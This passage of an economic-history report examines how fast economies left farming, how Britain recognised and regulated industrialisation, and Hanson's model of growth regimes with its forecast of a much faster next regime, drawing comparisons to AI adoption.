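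Such comparisons make late starters look faster because they include only countries that have finished, which leaves out those that started late and changed slowly. If a country's farm share fell below 50% in 1960, Yoo could measure its full transition in 1997 only if the share had reached 20% within 37 years.

### Dating the onset from recent data

Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke (2025), in *On the Transition to Sustained Growth*, devised a method that also works for countries in the middle of the transition. In their model, people can make a single good with either of two technologies:

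farm output = (M × farm workers)^(1 − α)

other output = S × other workers

M and S measure productivity. Land is fixed, so each additional farm worker adds less than the one before, and α determines how quickly this contribution shrinks. Outside farming, every worker adds the same amount, S. At first S is so low that everybody farms. Once S exceeds what the last farm worker adds, people start to leave, and they keep moving until an extra worker would add the same amount in either place. From then on,

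growth rate of the farm share = ((1 − α)/α) × m − (1/α) × s − n

where m and s are the growth rates of the two productivities and n is population growth. If α is 0.5, m is 1%, s is 2% and n is 1%, the farm share falls 4% a year. The model holds these rates constant, so the share falls at a constant rate too. This makes it possible to calculate when the share was 100%:

onset = today's date − ln(farm share today) / growth rate of the share

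For example, suppose farming employed 40% of workers in 2022 and its share was falling 1.5% a year. The logarithm of 0.4 is −0.916, and dividing it by −0.015 gives 61 years, so the onset was in 1961.

Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke used employment data from 1949–2016 for Britain and the United States and from 1991–2022 for other countries. The table gives some of their estimates. The last column is ln(0.1) divided by the logarithm of the annual factor.

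| Country | Estimated onset | Farm share as a multiple of the previous year's | Years for the share to fall from 100% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1812 | 0.979 | 108 |
| Sweden | 1851 | 0.982 | 130 |
| Japan | 1874 | 0.975 | 92 |
| United States | 1875 | 0.969 | 73 |
| Chile | 1933 | 0.965 | 65 |
| Ethiopia | 1959 | 0.993 | 343 |
| India | 1965 | 0.985 | 148 |
| China | 1977 | 0.968 | 71 |

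Countries that industrialised later have not consistently changed faster. China is changing at about the pace the United States did a century earlier, and India is changing more slowly than Britain did. Among the countries Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke list, the median transition time is 88 years for the 15 in Western Europe other than Britain and 139 years for the 38 developing countries. About two-thirds of the developing countries are slower than Britain.

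That group includes only countries whose income per head was below a quarter of the American level in 2016, so it leaves out the most successful latecomers, such as South Korea. Applied to South Korea's farm shares of 10.4% in 2000 and 6.6% in 2009, the formula gives an onset of about 1956 and a fall from 100% to 10% in 45 years. Late starters therefore include both the fastest and the slowest countries.

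### How well the model matches actual employment

The model's estimates can be checked against recorded farm shares from years that Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke did not use to make them. The exception is the American figure for 1954, which they did use.

| Country and year | Farm share in the model | Recorded farm share |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 1812 | 100% | about 42% (men in England and Wales) |
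| United States, 1900 | 46% | 40% |
| United States, 1954 | 8% | 9% |
| France, 1900 | 75% | 41% |
| France, 1954 | 19% | 26% |
| China, 1980 | 91% | 69% |

The model fits the United States well. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke call France an anomaly because farming employed nearly the same share of workers there as in the United States in 1900, but almost three times the American share in 1954. But the model also fits Britain, China and Japan poorly. It gives Japan a farm share of 9% in 1970, yet Japan's job mix that year resembled South Korea's in 1990, and farming employed 21% of South Korean workers in 1989, according to Country Studies' *Agriculture*.

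A likely reason is that the rate of decline often changes. In China, the share of workers in the primary sector, which is mostly farming, fell only from 83.5% in 1952 to 80.8% in 1970, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Number of Employed Persons at the Year-end by Type of Industry*. That is about 0.2% a year. Between 1970 and 1985 the rate was about 1.7%, and the model's estimate from recent data is 3.2%. Extending the recent rate backwards puts the onset too late and makes the transition look shorter than it was.

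The estimated onsets are more useful as dates when growth accelerated. Britain's estimated onset of 1812 is close to the acceleration in productivity that Bouscasse and colleagues found around 1810. Japan's, 1874, is six years after the Meiji Restoration brought in a government committed to industrialising. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke did not use income data to estimate the onsets, but they find that British and American income per head grew faster after those dates than before.

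Their other test is less convincing for Britain. In the model, income growth approaches a long-run rate, and the remaining gap shrinks each year by the same factor as the farm share. For the United States, the factor is 0.969 in the employment data and 0.977 in the income data, so the gap would halve in 22 or 30 years. For Britain, the factors are 0.979 and 0.997, so the gap would halve in about 33 or 230 years, although Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke describe the two factors as almost equal.

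The model also implies, oddly, that faster productivity growth in farming keeps workers on the land, because people in the model can consume unlimited amounts of its only good. Real people want only so much food, so more productive farms can release workers. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke reply to such criticism that more elaborate models still have to explain why recent farm employment predicts long-run growth in so many countries.

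### What made East Asia fast

Farming's share of South Korea's economy fell quickly because the country's income rose quickly. The economist Teignier finds that this share was about the same in South Korea as in the United States at each level of income. *Productivity Growth and Efficiency Dynamics of Korean Structural Transformation* puts the country's growth at 6% a year for six decades, fast enough to double output about every 12 years.

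Borrowed technology made such growth possible. In a 2008 draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn estimated how long each of 15 technologies took to reach each country after its invention. Use of a new technology grows steeply at first and then levels off, so steep growth implies that the technology arrived recently. By this method, they estimated that steam and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813 and in Japan in 1901. Japan adopted twentieth-century technologies sooner than most rich countries. South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore often adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but they adopted newer ones about as soon as rich countries did.

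This is evidence that adoption and growth went together, but it doesn't show how much growth adoption caused, because fast-growing countries can also afford more new equipment. Economists disagree even about how much of East Asia's growth came from higher productivity rather than more labour and capital. For Singapore, one estimate of productivity growth is −0.7% a year and another is 2.2%.

Exports let factories grow much faster than demand at home. South Korean manufacturing output rose 17% a year in the 1960s, according to K-Developedia, doubling about every four and a half years. A poor country's own consumers could hardly have bought so much. Trade can also feed people who leave farming. Teignier cites an argument by the economist Kiminori Matsuyama that Belgium and New England industrialised early because they could import food from Holland and the American South. Food imports mattered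 in South Korea too, where only 22% of the land is suitable for crops.

Migration supplied the workers. In 1963, 63% of South Koreans lived in rural areas, and the new jobs were mostly in cities. Timmer and Akkus list migration from the countryside to cities as one of the four main features of every successful country's transformation.

The effect of state policy is harder to isolate. Until 1979, the South Korean government subsidised exports heavily and protected industry from imports while reducing tariffs on food, and farming's share of jobs fell sharply. In the 1980s the government ended the export subsidies and cut industrial tariffs, yet industry's share of jobs kept growing until about 1990. The subsidies may have helped at the start, but by the 1980s industry no longer depended on them.

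### Technology arrives sooner, but countries use it unequally

Evidence from many technologies supports part of the claim that later transitions are faster. Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimate that countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. An earlier draft of the study found that this lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report that differences between countries in their use of a technology shrank three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

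But a technology can reach a country without many people using it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) separates the date of arrival from the intensity of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. A country has an adoption lag if its curve of use resembles another country's but starts later. It uses the technology less intensively if its curve stays lower after adjusting for the lag and for income.

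Their trends imply that a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach Western countries and 79 to reach the rest of the world. For one invented in 1983, the figures are about 11 and 14 years. However, the gap in how intensively countries used technologies was wider for newer inventions. Non-Western countries used technologies 47% as intensively as Western ones on average, and their relative intensity was about 39% lower for a technology invented a century later.

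Comin and Mestieri calculate that these patterns can account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap. Western countries were 1.9 times as rich as the others in 1820 and 7.2 times as rich in 2000. Late arrival explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains it in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri inferred their estimates from the shapes of curves rather than records of first use, and discarded about a third of them as implausible or imprecise.

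Newer data show a possible reversal. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) added mobile networks and green technologies. The average lag was two years for 4G networks but 56 for solar power, so recent technologies do not all spread quickly. Developing countries' measured intensity for 4G was 135% of that of rich countries. However, the data count people living within range of a 4G signal, whether or not they use it, so the figure is better evidence of coverage than of intensive use.

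Latecomers' factories do not catch up automatically, either. *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing* (Herrendorf and colleagues, 2026) found no general tendency for less productive countries to close the productivity gap in manufacturing between 1990 and 2018. An earlier study had found one, but Herrendorf and colleagues argue that its data were unsuitable for comparing productivity changes across countries. People who leave farming may not go into factories at all. *A Technology-Gap Model of Premature Deindustrialization* (Fujiwara and Matsuyama, 2020) describes how manufacturing peaks at a smaller share of the economy, and at a lower income, in late industrialisers than in early ones.

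These differences have made the worldwide overlap very long. *Labor Migration Out of Agriculture in Today's World* (Hu, 2023) reports that farming's share of the world's jobs fell from 43% in 1991 to 27% in 2020. Hu assumes that the movement out of farming began around 1700. More than three centuries later, 870 million people still worked in agriculture.

### Catching up and leading

South Korea's experience is evidence of how fast a country can reorganise when others have already developed the technology. A country at the frontier also has to wait for inventors to make the new methods work. The four East Asian economies grew about 6% a year per head between 1960 and 1995, while Comin and Mestieri put long-run frontier growth at about 2%. The extra growth ends once a country has caught up. Britain and the United States are therefore closer parallels for a transition at the frontier, though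 America also borrowed much of its early technology.

Even South Korea did not move out of farming faster than a change of generations would allow. If farmers worked for 40 years and no young people replaced them, farming would lose nine-tenths of its workers in 36 years without anyone changing jobs. South Korea took 41 years to cut farming's share of workers from 65% to 10%. Many South Koreans did leave farming in mid-career, but the overall pace did not require it. None of these cases shows how an economy would cope if most workers had to change occupation within a decade.

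The experience of countries that industrialised later is a better guide to how firms will adopt AI than to how fast developers will improve it, because a company that buys an AI system is borrowing technology, even if the developer is in the same city. AI is already spreading quickly between countries. Fink and colleagues report that the United States generated over 70% of the world's generative AI traffic at launch but only about 25% a month later. However, traffic figures do not measure how much work people hand over to AI, and in the twentieth century, differences in how intensively countries used new technologies sustained the gaps between them more than differences in when those technologies arrived.

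## When Britons noticed industrialisation, and how long their laws took to respond

Britons in the late eighteenth century had no industrial economy to visit, unlike South Korea's leaders in 1960, and they needed decades to understand what was happening to their country. This delay is the recognition lag, the time from the start of a change until contemporaries understand that a general change is under way. The response lag then runs until an enforced law or a working institution deals with the change. A convenient starting point for Britain is 1771, when Richard Arkwright built a water-powered cotton-spinning mill at Cromford in Derbyshire.

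### Why the economists expected growth to stop

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, five years after Cromford. Smith thought that a country's soil, climate and position limited its wealth, and that wages and profits would both be low once it reached that limit. He judged how close a country was by its interest rates, because lenders accept less when profitable uses for money run short. The Dutch government could borrow at 2% and the English at 3%, so Holland seemed to be near its limit and England further from its own.

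*The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* treats this as a sensible reading of the evidence. About 40% of Dutch workers were in agriculture in the 1670s, and the share among English men did not fall that low until around 1800. The Dutch had also moved into towns earlier, but then their economy stalled, and the urban share of the population fell from 34% in 1700 to under 30% in 1800. Anyone who compared England with the Dutch, who had the most successful economy of the previous century, would have expected England's economy to level off too.

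Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than the food supply. David Ricardo gave the clearest account of the limit to growth in 1817. He argued that because the supply of land is fixed, farmers in a growing economy must use poorer land or work good land harder. Each extra worker or pound of capital then adds less output than the one before, until growth stops.

The argument was sound for an economy that got its energy from plants, but Britain was already escaping that dependence by burning coal. The historian Tony Wrigley points out in a VoxEU column that smelting iron with charcoal on the scale of the mid-nineteenth century would have required woodland over the whole of Britain. Smith, Malthus and Ricardo missed what coal implied, and Wrigley says in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* that all three dismissed the possibility of what later generations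 called an industrial revolution. In the middle of the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill still worried about the shortage of land.

*The Classical Theory of Economic Growth* gives these economists more credit, saying they studied growth because the changes around them were so impressive. The two views are compatible, since a person can notice that an economy is growing and still expect the growth to end, as it always had before.

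### Who noticed earlier

Textile workers were among the first to react. In 1779, eight years after Cromford, rioters attacked spinning machinery. Acemoglu and Johnson quote cotton spinners who complained to a parliamentary committee at about that time that the jennies, small machines people could use at home, belonged to the poor, while the patent machines in factories generally belonged to the rich. The spinners identified who would gain from the new system well before most economists discussed the question.

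Attacks on spinning machines then stopped, because the boom in handloom weaving gave work to people who had lost jobs in spinning. Many economists of the time wrongly concluded from this that machinery would be equally painless in every trade.

*The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution* (Hardy, 2016) traces early statements by writers who saw a larger change. In 1789 the journalist William Combe wrote that Arkwright's machine had "portended a considerable revolution in the manufactures of Great Britain". The poet Robert Southey complained in 1812 that machinery had caused a "moral revolution" over the previous 40 years, mostly for the worse. In 1814 the statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote with astonishment about the progress of manufactures.

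People who knew Manchester were better placed to notice industrialisation. John Aikin, whom Davies quotes, wrote in 1795 that the future progress of British commerce was "beyond the reach of calculation". In an extract in *John Aiken on Industrialization in and around Manchester 1795*, he also described the extra business that cotton had brought to paper mills and ironmongers.

Foreigners also came to look. Riello and O'Brien (2004), in *Reconstructing the Industrial Revolution*, examined about 90 diaries and travel accounts, most of them from between 1815 and 1851. The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville described 30 or 40 factories towering over Manchester from the hilltops, and a Swiss visitor compared factory chimneys to Egyptian obelisks. Manufacturers knew their methods were valuable and often kept visitors out. One Birmingham gunmaker turned away the king of Saxony. Most travellers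 described only what they could see, and the French economist Michel Chevalier criticised them for never asking where the wealth came from.

The name "industrial revolution" came from the Continent. Its early users, according to Riello and O'Brien, included a writer named Otto in 1799, the French economist Adolphe Blanqui in 1837 and Friedrich Engels in the 1840s. In 1845 Engels described a transformation of English society that had begun with the steam engine and cotton machinery. The phrase became standard among British historians only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures on the subject were published in 1884, 113 years after Cromford.

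Historians disagree about how much Britain's rulers understood before then. Riello and O'Brien think educated Britons could see only parts of the process before about 1850. Most of the elite lived in the countryside and spent seasons in London or Bath, and large areas of the country still looked much as they always had. Hardy's evidence suggests that Britain's rulers noticed earlier. In 1822 the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, told Parliament that anyone who had left the country before 1792 and now returned would find it "entirely altered". William Huskisson, the minister responsible for trade, said in 1824 that nothing in the history of commerce compared with the rise in cotton exports.

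Hardy also explains the timing of such statements. Britain was at war with France for most of 1793–1815, so people could fear that the growth of manufacturing was a product of the war. The slump after 1815 seemed to confirm that fear, but the recovery of the early 1820s removed it.

Liverpool and Huskisson knew that cotton and steam had permanently changed the country, but this fell short of recognising that most people's lives would soon depend on industry. The recognition lag was therefore about 50 years for a lasting change in manufacturing and about 75 years for the new kind of society that Engels described. Workers saw the threat to their own trades in under ten years.

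### What the available statistics could show

Governments had counted exports and imports since long before Cromford, and these figures showed the change most clearly. Acemoglu and Johnson report that cotton goods rose from 6% of British exports in 1784–1786 to 42% in 1814–1816. Cotton's share of total output was much smaller, at about 1% in the early 1780s and 7% to 8% in 1811–1813. The fastest-growing industry was therefore more visible in trade figures than the many trades that had hardly changed.

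Until the first census in 1801, nobody knew how many people lived in Britain. According to Toynbee's *Lectures on The Industrial Revolution in England*, opponents of a census proposed in 1753 defeated it as "subversive of the last remains of English liberty". In the late eighteenth century, a sizeable minority of educated people thought the population was stagnant or falling. The 1801 census and those that followed every ten years showed rapid growth. Officials worried mainly about its effect on the cost of poor relief.

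No one at the time measured national output, which economists reconstructed only in the twentieth century. Even accurate figures might not have helped Britons much in noticing industrialisation. If Crafts's 1985 estimates are right, output per head rose by less than 8% in the 21 years to 1801, which hardly anyone would have called a revolution.

Facts about the ages, hours and health of factory workers were more useful to lawmakers. Doctors in Lancashire began gathering them 13 years after the mill at Cromford opened.

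### Early action by magistrates, doctors and a judge

In 1784 a fever broke out at a cotton works in Radcliffe, near Manchester, and Lancashire's magistrates asked the physician Thomas Percival and several colleagues to investigate. *A History of Factory Legislation* (Hutchins and Harrison, 1911) reports that the doctors could not find the source of the fever, but blamed crowding, foul air and overwork for making it worse. They recommended a longer midday break and an earlier end to the working day for all mill workers, and considered this essential for children under 14.

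The magistrates had some power to act because many of the children were parish apprentices. Under the Elizabethan Poor Law, parish officers bound orphans and destitute children to an employer, and magistrates had to approve each contract. The Lancashire court resolved that magistrates should refuse approval if a mill made children work at night or for more than ten hours a day. It sent the resolution to seven other counties and had newspapers in Manchester and Liverpool print it. The Peel Web reproduces the text as *Magistrates' resolution, 1794*, but Hutchins and Harrison's date of 1784 fits the doctors' inquiry better. By their dating, the court adopted a ten-hour limit 63 years before Parliament did.

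In 1796 Percival and his associates went further and, as the new Manchester Board of Health, proposed asking Parliament for general laws on factory work. Their colleague John Ferriar appealed to self-interest, warning that fevers bred among the poor endangered the rich.

In 1801 a court applied existing law to similar abuses. A man named Jouvaux had taken 16 apprentices to do embroidery, given them two beds to share and worked them until some were nearly crippled. The judge sentenced him to 12 months' hard labour and censured the parish officers and magistrates who had approved the contracts. He said that manufacturers who could not carry on their trade without such children should abandon it.

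These cases support the view that Britain's old institutions adapted early. Magistrates in Birmingham also decided against sending apprentices to cotton mills, and those in the West Riding of Yorkshire adopted a ten-hour rule in 1803. Under the old system of poor relief, parishes also supported adults who were out of work, and from the 1790s many topped up low wages when bread was expensive.

There is good evidence that some local authorities understood the problem, but much weaker evidence that they solved it. Hutchins and Harrison could not say how many magistrates followed Lancashire's example, and the parishes had created part of the problem by paying employers to take children from their care. The rules also covered only parish apprentices. Early mills stood beside remote streams, where labour was scarce and apprentices were valuable. Once steam engines let manufacturers build in towns,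 they could hire local children whose parents sent them to work, and magistrates had no authority over those contracts.

### The laws, with dates

The table lists the main national responses. The handloom inquiries were a select committee of 1834–1835 and a royal commission of 1837–1841.

| Year | Measure | Years since 1771 | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1802 | First factory act, mainly for apprentices | 31 | Very little |
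| 1819 | Age and hour limits for children in cotton mills | 48 | Very little |
| 1824 | Repeal of the ban on trade unions | 53 | Took effect, but Parliament restricted unions again in 1825 |
| 1832 | Vote for more of the middle class | 61 | Yes |
| 1833 | Factory act with paid inspectors | 62 | Partial |
| 1834 | New Poor Law | 63 | Yes, though northern towns resisted |
| 1834–1841 | Inquiries into handloom weavers | 63–70 | No law to protect weavers' pay followed |
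| 1847 | Ten Hours Act | 76 | Partial until amended in 1850 and 1853 |
| 1848 | Public Health Act | 77 | Patchy, since many towns could opt out |
| 1867 | Vote for many working men in towns | 96 | Yes |
| 1871 | Full legal status for trade unions | 100 | Yes, though picketing remained risky until 1875 |
| 1884 | Vote for many working men in the countryside | 113 | Yes |

Sir Robert Peel, a cotton manufacturer and father of the later prime minister, promoted the 1802 act. He told Parliament that his own mills were badly run and that he had no time to fix them himself. The act limited apprentices to 12 hours a day, phased out their night work and required some schooling. It passed with little opposition because members saw it as a matter of poor relief. When one member proposed covering all factory workers, others objected that Parliament should not extend an apprentices' law to free labour.

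Magistrates were supposed to appoint two unpaid visitors to inspect the mills in their area. Innes reports in *Origins of the Factory Acts* that many counties did so at first, but that appointments then declined, few visitors sent in reports, and owners increasingly failed to register their mills. UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation* adds that visitors often knew the owners socially. Innes still thinks the act mattered, because later reformers could argue that Parliament had already accepted responsibility for factory conditions.

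Robert Owen, who ran a large cotton mill at New Lanark in Scotland, drafted a stronger law in 1815. The table compares it with the act that Parliament passed four years later.

| | Owen's draft | The 1819 act |
|---|---|---|
| Mills covered | Cotton, wool, flax and others | Cotton only |
| Minimum age | 10 | 9 |
| Daily limit, without meals | 10½ hours for those under 18 | 12 hours for those under 16 |
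| Inspection | Paid, qualified inspectors | Local magistrates |

Owen had practical evidence from New Lanark, which had cut its working day from 14 hours to 12, including meal breaks. He told a parliamentary committee that the workers were healthier and made up most of the lost output by paying closer attention to the machines. New Lanark was one well-run mill with an owner who wanted the experiment to succeed. Other manufacturers therefore had some reason to doubt that they would do as well, but they had no comparable evidence that shorter hours would ruin them.

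The 1833 act finally created paid inspectors. It barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited those aged 9 to 13 to 48 hours a week and required them to have two hours of schooling a day. UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* says that four inspectors had to cover 4,000 mills. Visiting one mill every working day, each inspector would have needed more than three years to see a quarter of them once. Many owners evaded the law, and fines were small. A later list of prosecutions from The National Archives includes a Burnley employer who paid £3, plus costs, for employing two young people without medical certificates.

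Even the Ten Hours Act of 1847 had a large loophole. Employers kept their mills running longer by having groups of women and young people start and stop at different times, which made it very hard for an inspector to check how long any one person had worked. Throndson notes in *A Question of Principle or Degree* that reformers first proposed a ten-hour bill in 1831 and that Parliament passed another act in 1850 to close the loopholes. The 1850 act fixed starting and stopping times and, in exchange, allowed an extra half-hour of work on weekdays.

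Parliament took longer to respond to conditions in towns than in factories. Manchester's population quadrupled between 1801 and 1851, and in parts of the city 33 privies served 7,095 people, or one for every 215. The Public Health Act of 1848 let towns set up local boards to build sewers and supply water. A central board could impose a local board only where the annual death rate was above 23 per 1,000, and Parliament abolished the central board ten years later.

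The New Poor Law of 1834 acquired a strong central authority faster than the other measures, but it mostly reduced protection. It aimed to stop parishes from topping up wages and to make able-bodied people enter a workhouse to get help. This response to industrialisation made matters worse for handloom weavers whose pay had collapsed.

### Why the response took so long

Parliament could act quickly when property was at risk. Stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire began breaking machines in 1811, and by March 1812 Parliament had made destroying stocking frames a capital offence. Slow procedures therefore cannot explain why Parliament took until 1833 to provide for factory inspectors to protect children.

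Fewer than 10% of men could vote before 1832, and landowners dominated Parliament. This helps explain why Parliament banned unions in 1799–1800 and did nothing to support weavers' pay. The limited franchise explains the factory laws less well, because the acts of 1833 and 1847 passed before most working men could vote. Many landowners were willing to regulate factories because they did not own any. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, factory owners were more directly opposed to workers' interests than the aristocracy was, and the reform of 1832 gave those owners more political power.

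Opponents of regulation could draw on economic doctrine for a respectable argument. Owen recalled that they first claimed Parliament should never interfere in how masters ran their businesses. When that failed, they argued that working 14 or 15 hours a day in a hot, dusty mill did children no harm, and a committee spent two sessions of Parliament on the question.

Older attitudes to child labour also slowed recognition of the harm. Eighteenth-century writers admired districts where five-year-olds earned their keep, and a 1770 essay proposed that workhouses employ poor children for at least 12 hours a day from the age of four. Hutchins and Harrison conclude that the factory system took over an existing practice. Manufacturers could fairly complain that Parliament had singled them out, because conditions in weavers' cellars and small workshops were sometimes worse. But factories were easier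 to regulate because they were large and visible.

The lack of inspectors was probably the most important practical obstacle. Without them, the laws had little effect, and Parliament received little reliable information about whether the laws were working. The Peel Web reports that manufacturers themselves suggested inspectors when they gave evidence to the royal commission of 1833. Owners who obeyed the law had good reason to want their competitors to obey it too.

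### Ricardo, Thompson and the power of workers

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new machinery benefits workers only under certain technical and political conditions. They take the technical conditions from Ricardo. He told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but in 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to a new edition of the *Principles* and acknowledged that his opinion had changed considerably.

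The reasoning depends on the difference between average and marginal output. Suppose ten weavers make 100 metres of cloth a day, and a factory then makes 200 metres with four people minding the looms. Average output per worker rises from 10 metres to 50. But if the looms need only four minders, a fifth would add nothing, and six people have to look for other work. Their wages will hold up only if the industry expands enough to need them, other industries hire them, or the new technology creates new tasks.

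In *The Making of the English Working Class*, the historian E. P. Thompson described how weavers who had set their own hours at home became factory hands under close supervision. The law stopped them from bargaining together, while employers could agree, with no fear of prosecution, not to hire one another's former workers. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that workers gained a proper share only after about 1850, when railways and heavy industry created new tasks, more men could vote and unions had more bargaining power.

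Their account of why Ricardo changed position is plausible but circumstantial. Ricardo sat on a committee on the Poor Laws from 1819. That year, troops broke up a reform meeting of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester, where weavers' distress was a major grievance. But no document links the new chapter to the weavers. The economist John Barton had put a similar argument to Ricardo in 1817, who rejected it.

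The timing also fits the technical condition better than the political one. In Crafts's figures, real wages had nearly caught up with output per worker by about 1850, but many working men in towns could not vote until 1867, and unions did not gain full legal status until 1871. Votes and unions therefore came too late to have started the wage gains, though they may have helped to sustain the later ones.

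### Time available and time used

The history of child labour in factories shows how long each stage of the response took. The doctors' report of 1784 came 13 years after Cromford, and the Manchester Board of Health considered asking for a law 12 years after that. Parliament passed one six years later, then took 31 years to appoint anyone to enforce it. Of the 62 years from Cromford to the first inspectors, 49 came after a public authority had recognised the harm and proposed a remedy.

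A child who started in a mill at the age of nine in 1784 was 58 when the 1833 act passed. Industrialisation was slow enough for Parliament to protect later generations of children, but Parliament protected almost none of the first generation. Weavers did even worse, because most had left the trade or were about to when the royal commission reported in 1841.

In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an essay on AI and earlier technologies, Kishtainy (2025) argues that governments today have tools for influencing the economy that they lacked in the early nineteenth century. That is true of economic policy in general, but Parliament already had a workable design for protecting factory children. Owen's 1815 draft provided for paid inspectors, and Parliament did not use the design for 18 years.

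## Hanson's model of past growth regimes and what it implies for the next

Each case so far covers one transition, usually in one region or trade. Hanson fitted a single model to world output across the transitions from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, and used it to forecast a third.

Hanson's forecast changed as he revised the work. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he expected a new regime within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. The May 2000 draft shortened the doubling time to about two weeks. The abstract of the December 2000 version, in which Hanson calls the evidence weak, puts it at "days, not years". The figures below are from the May 2000 draft unless otherwise dated.

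### The data and the first fit

Hanson used 54 estimates of world output, from 2 million BC to AD 2000. Economic statistics cover only the last century or two, so for earlier dates he relied on the economist Brad De Long, who started from population estimates and inferred income per head from how fast the population was growing. De Long's figures before 10,000 BC came from a single speculative source. Hanson replaced them with population estimates of about 10,000 in 2 million BC, based on genetic evidence, and about half a million in 750,000 BC.

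Hanson first tried a plain sum of exponential terms, one for each regime. It fitted well, with an average error of 1.8%, but only after he included a fourth term that doubled every 58 years and became the largest in 1730. He could not match this term to any known method of production. The term seems to be needed because a plain sum switches from farming to industry much faster than the world economy did.

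### A parameter for the sharpness of a transition

To avoid the unexplained term, Hanson combined the old regime x and the new regime y with a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The power a determines how sharply one regime gives way to the other.

- At a = 1, the formula is the plain sum.
- Above 1, the regimes are substitutes and the transition is sharper. As a grows, it approaches an instant switch to the larger regime.
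- Between 0 and 1, the regimes are complements and the transition is slower.
- Below 0, the slower regime ends up setting the growth rate, however fast the other one grows.

Hanson describes the case a = 0 as x multiplied by y, but the formula as written has no finite limit there. As a approaches 0, x^a + y^a approaches 2, and 2^(1/a) grows without bound. Giving each term a weight of one half makes the limit the square root of xy. Hanson is still right that the two regimes keep equal influence forever in this case, so the transition never ends.

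With this formula, three regimes were enough.

| Regime | Doubling time | Crossover | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | – | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 0.094 |

The average error was 1.7%, compared with 1.8% for the plain sum, which has the same number of free parameters. The data therefore give little reason to prefer either formula, although the plain sum puts industry's crossover 117 years earlier and gives industry a doubling time of 15 years rather than 6.3.

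Hanson takes the two powers to mean that farming mostly replaced foraging, while farming and industry helped each other grow. The regional evidence is consistent with both conclusions.

The crossover in 2020 is harder to interpret. The programmer Hal Finney asked whether farming could really still be producing more than industry in 2000. Hanson promised to look into it in his reply, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000). Hanson concedes in the May draft that much of the non-farming economy would have to count as "old". The two terms cannot be read as the output of two sectors, because when x equals y, the formula makes total output 2^(1/a) times either one. That multiple is 2 in a plain sum (a = 1), but about 1,600 when a is 0.094.

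### How long each transition takes

Hanson does not give the length of each transition, but it follows from his parameters. As in the simple two-sector sum, total growth is a weighted average of the two regimes' growth rates. The new regime's weight is now

w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

which equals its share of output only when a is 1.

The ratio w / (1 − w) equals (y/x)^a, so it grows at a times the gap between the two growth rates. When w rises from 10% to 90%, this ratio rises from 1/9 to 9, which is 81-fold. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so

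time from 10% to 90% = 4.39 / (a × gap in growth rates)

For farming, the gap is 0.076% per year and *a* is 2.4, which gives about 2,400 years, from roughly 6060 to 3650 BC. For industry, the gap is 10.9% per year and *a* is 0.094, which gives about 430 years, from roughly 1806 to 2234.

Industry's transition is much shorter than farming's in years, but it lasts about 68 of industry's doubling times, while farming's lasted about 3 of its own. When the new regime grows far faster than the old one, the transition takes about 6.3/a of the new regime's doubling times. With a plain sum (a = 1), a regime that doubled every 6.3 years would have gone from 10% to 90% in only 40 years.

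Hanson later wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the past transitions were similarly sudden. That is hard to reconcile with the May parameters. The two transitions differ just as much when measured against the old regime's doubling time, since the transition to farming took about a hundredth of a foraging doubling time and the transition to industry took almost half of a farming one.

### The forecast

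Hanson assumed that the next regime would speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones had. Farming grew about 246 times as fast as foraging, and industry grows about 144 times as fast as farming did. He added a third ratio from biology. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, so foraging economies grew about 152 times as fast as brains had. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.3 and about 2.1 weeks for the next regime.

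Hanson called this "remarkably precise", but the precision depends on the formula. The plain sum gives doubling times of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years for the next regime. The longest of these is about 90 times the longest from the other formula, although both formulas fit past growth almost equally well.

The table applies the transition formula to both sets of forecasts. These are calculations from Hanson's parameters, not figures he published.

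| Next regime's doubling time | a | Time from 10% to 90% weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 weeks | 2.4, as for farming | 6 weeks |
| 2.3 weeks | 0.094, as for industry | 3 years |
| 1 year | 1, a plain sum | 7 years |
| 4 years | 1, a plain sum | 35 years |

Hanson illustrated the 2.3-week case with a transition as gradual as the one to industry. He supposed that the new regime added less than 0.4 percentage points to the growth rate in 2040 and 6 points in 2041, its first noticeable effect. By 2047, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it had between 2 million BC and 2040. The formula implies a slightly gentler start. With *a* = 0.094, the new regime's contribution to growth rises a little over fourfold each year, so 6 points in 2041 would follow about 1.4 points in 2040.

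The year 2041 was only an example. To estimate when the next transition might come, Hanson assumed that each regime lasts for a similar number of doublings. Depending on how he counted the doublings, the three-regime model gave dates of 1976 and 1996, which had already passed, and 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120.

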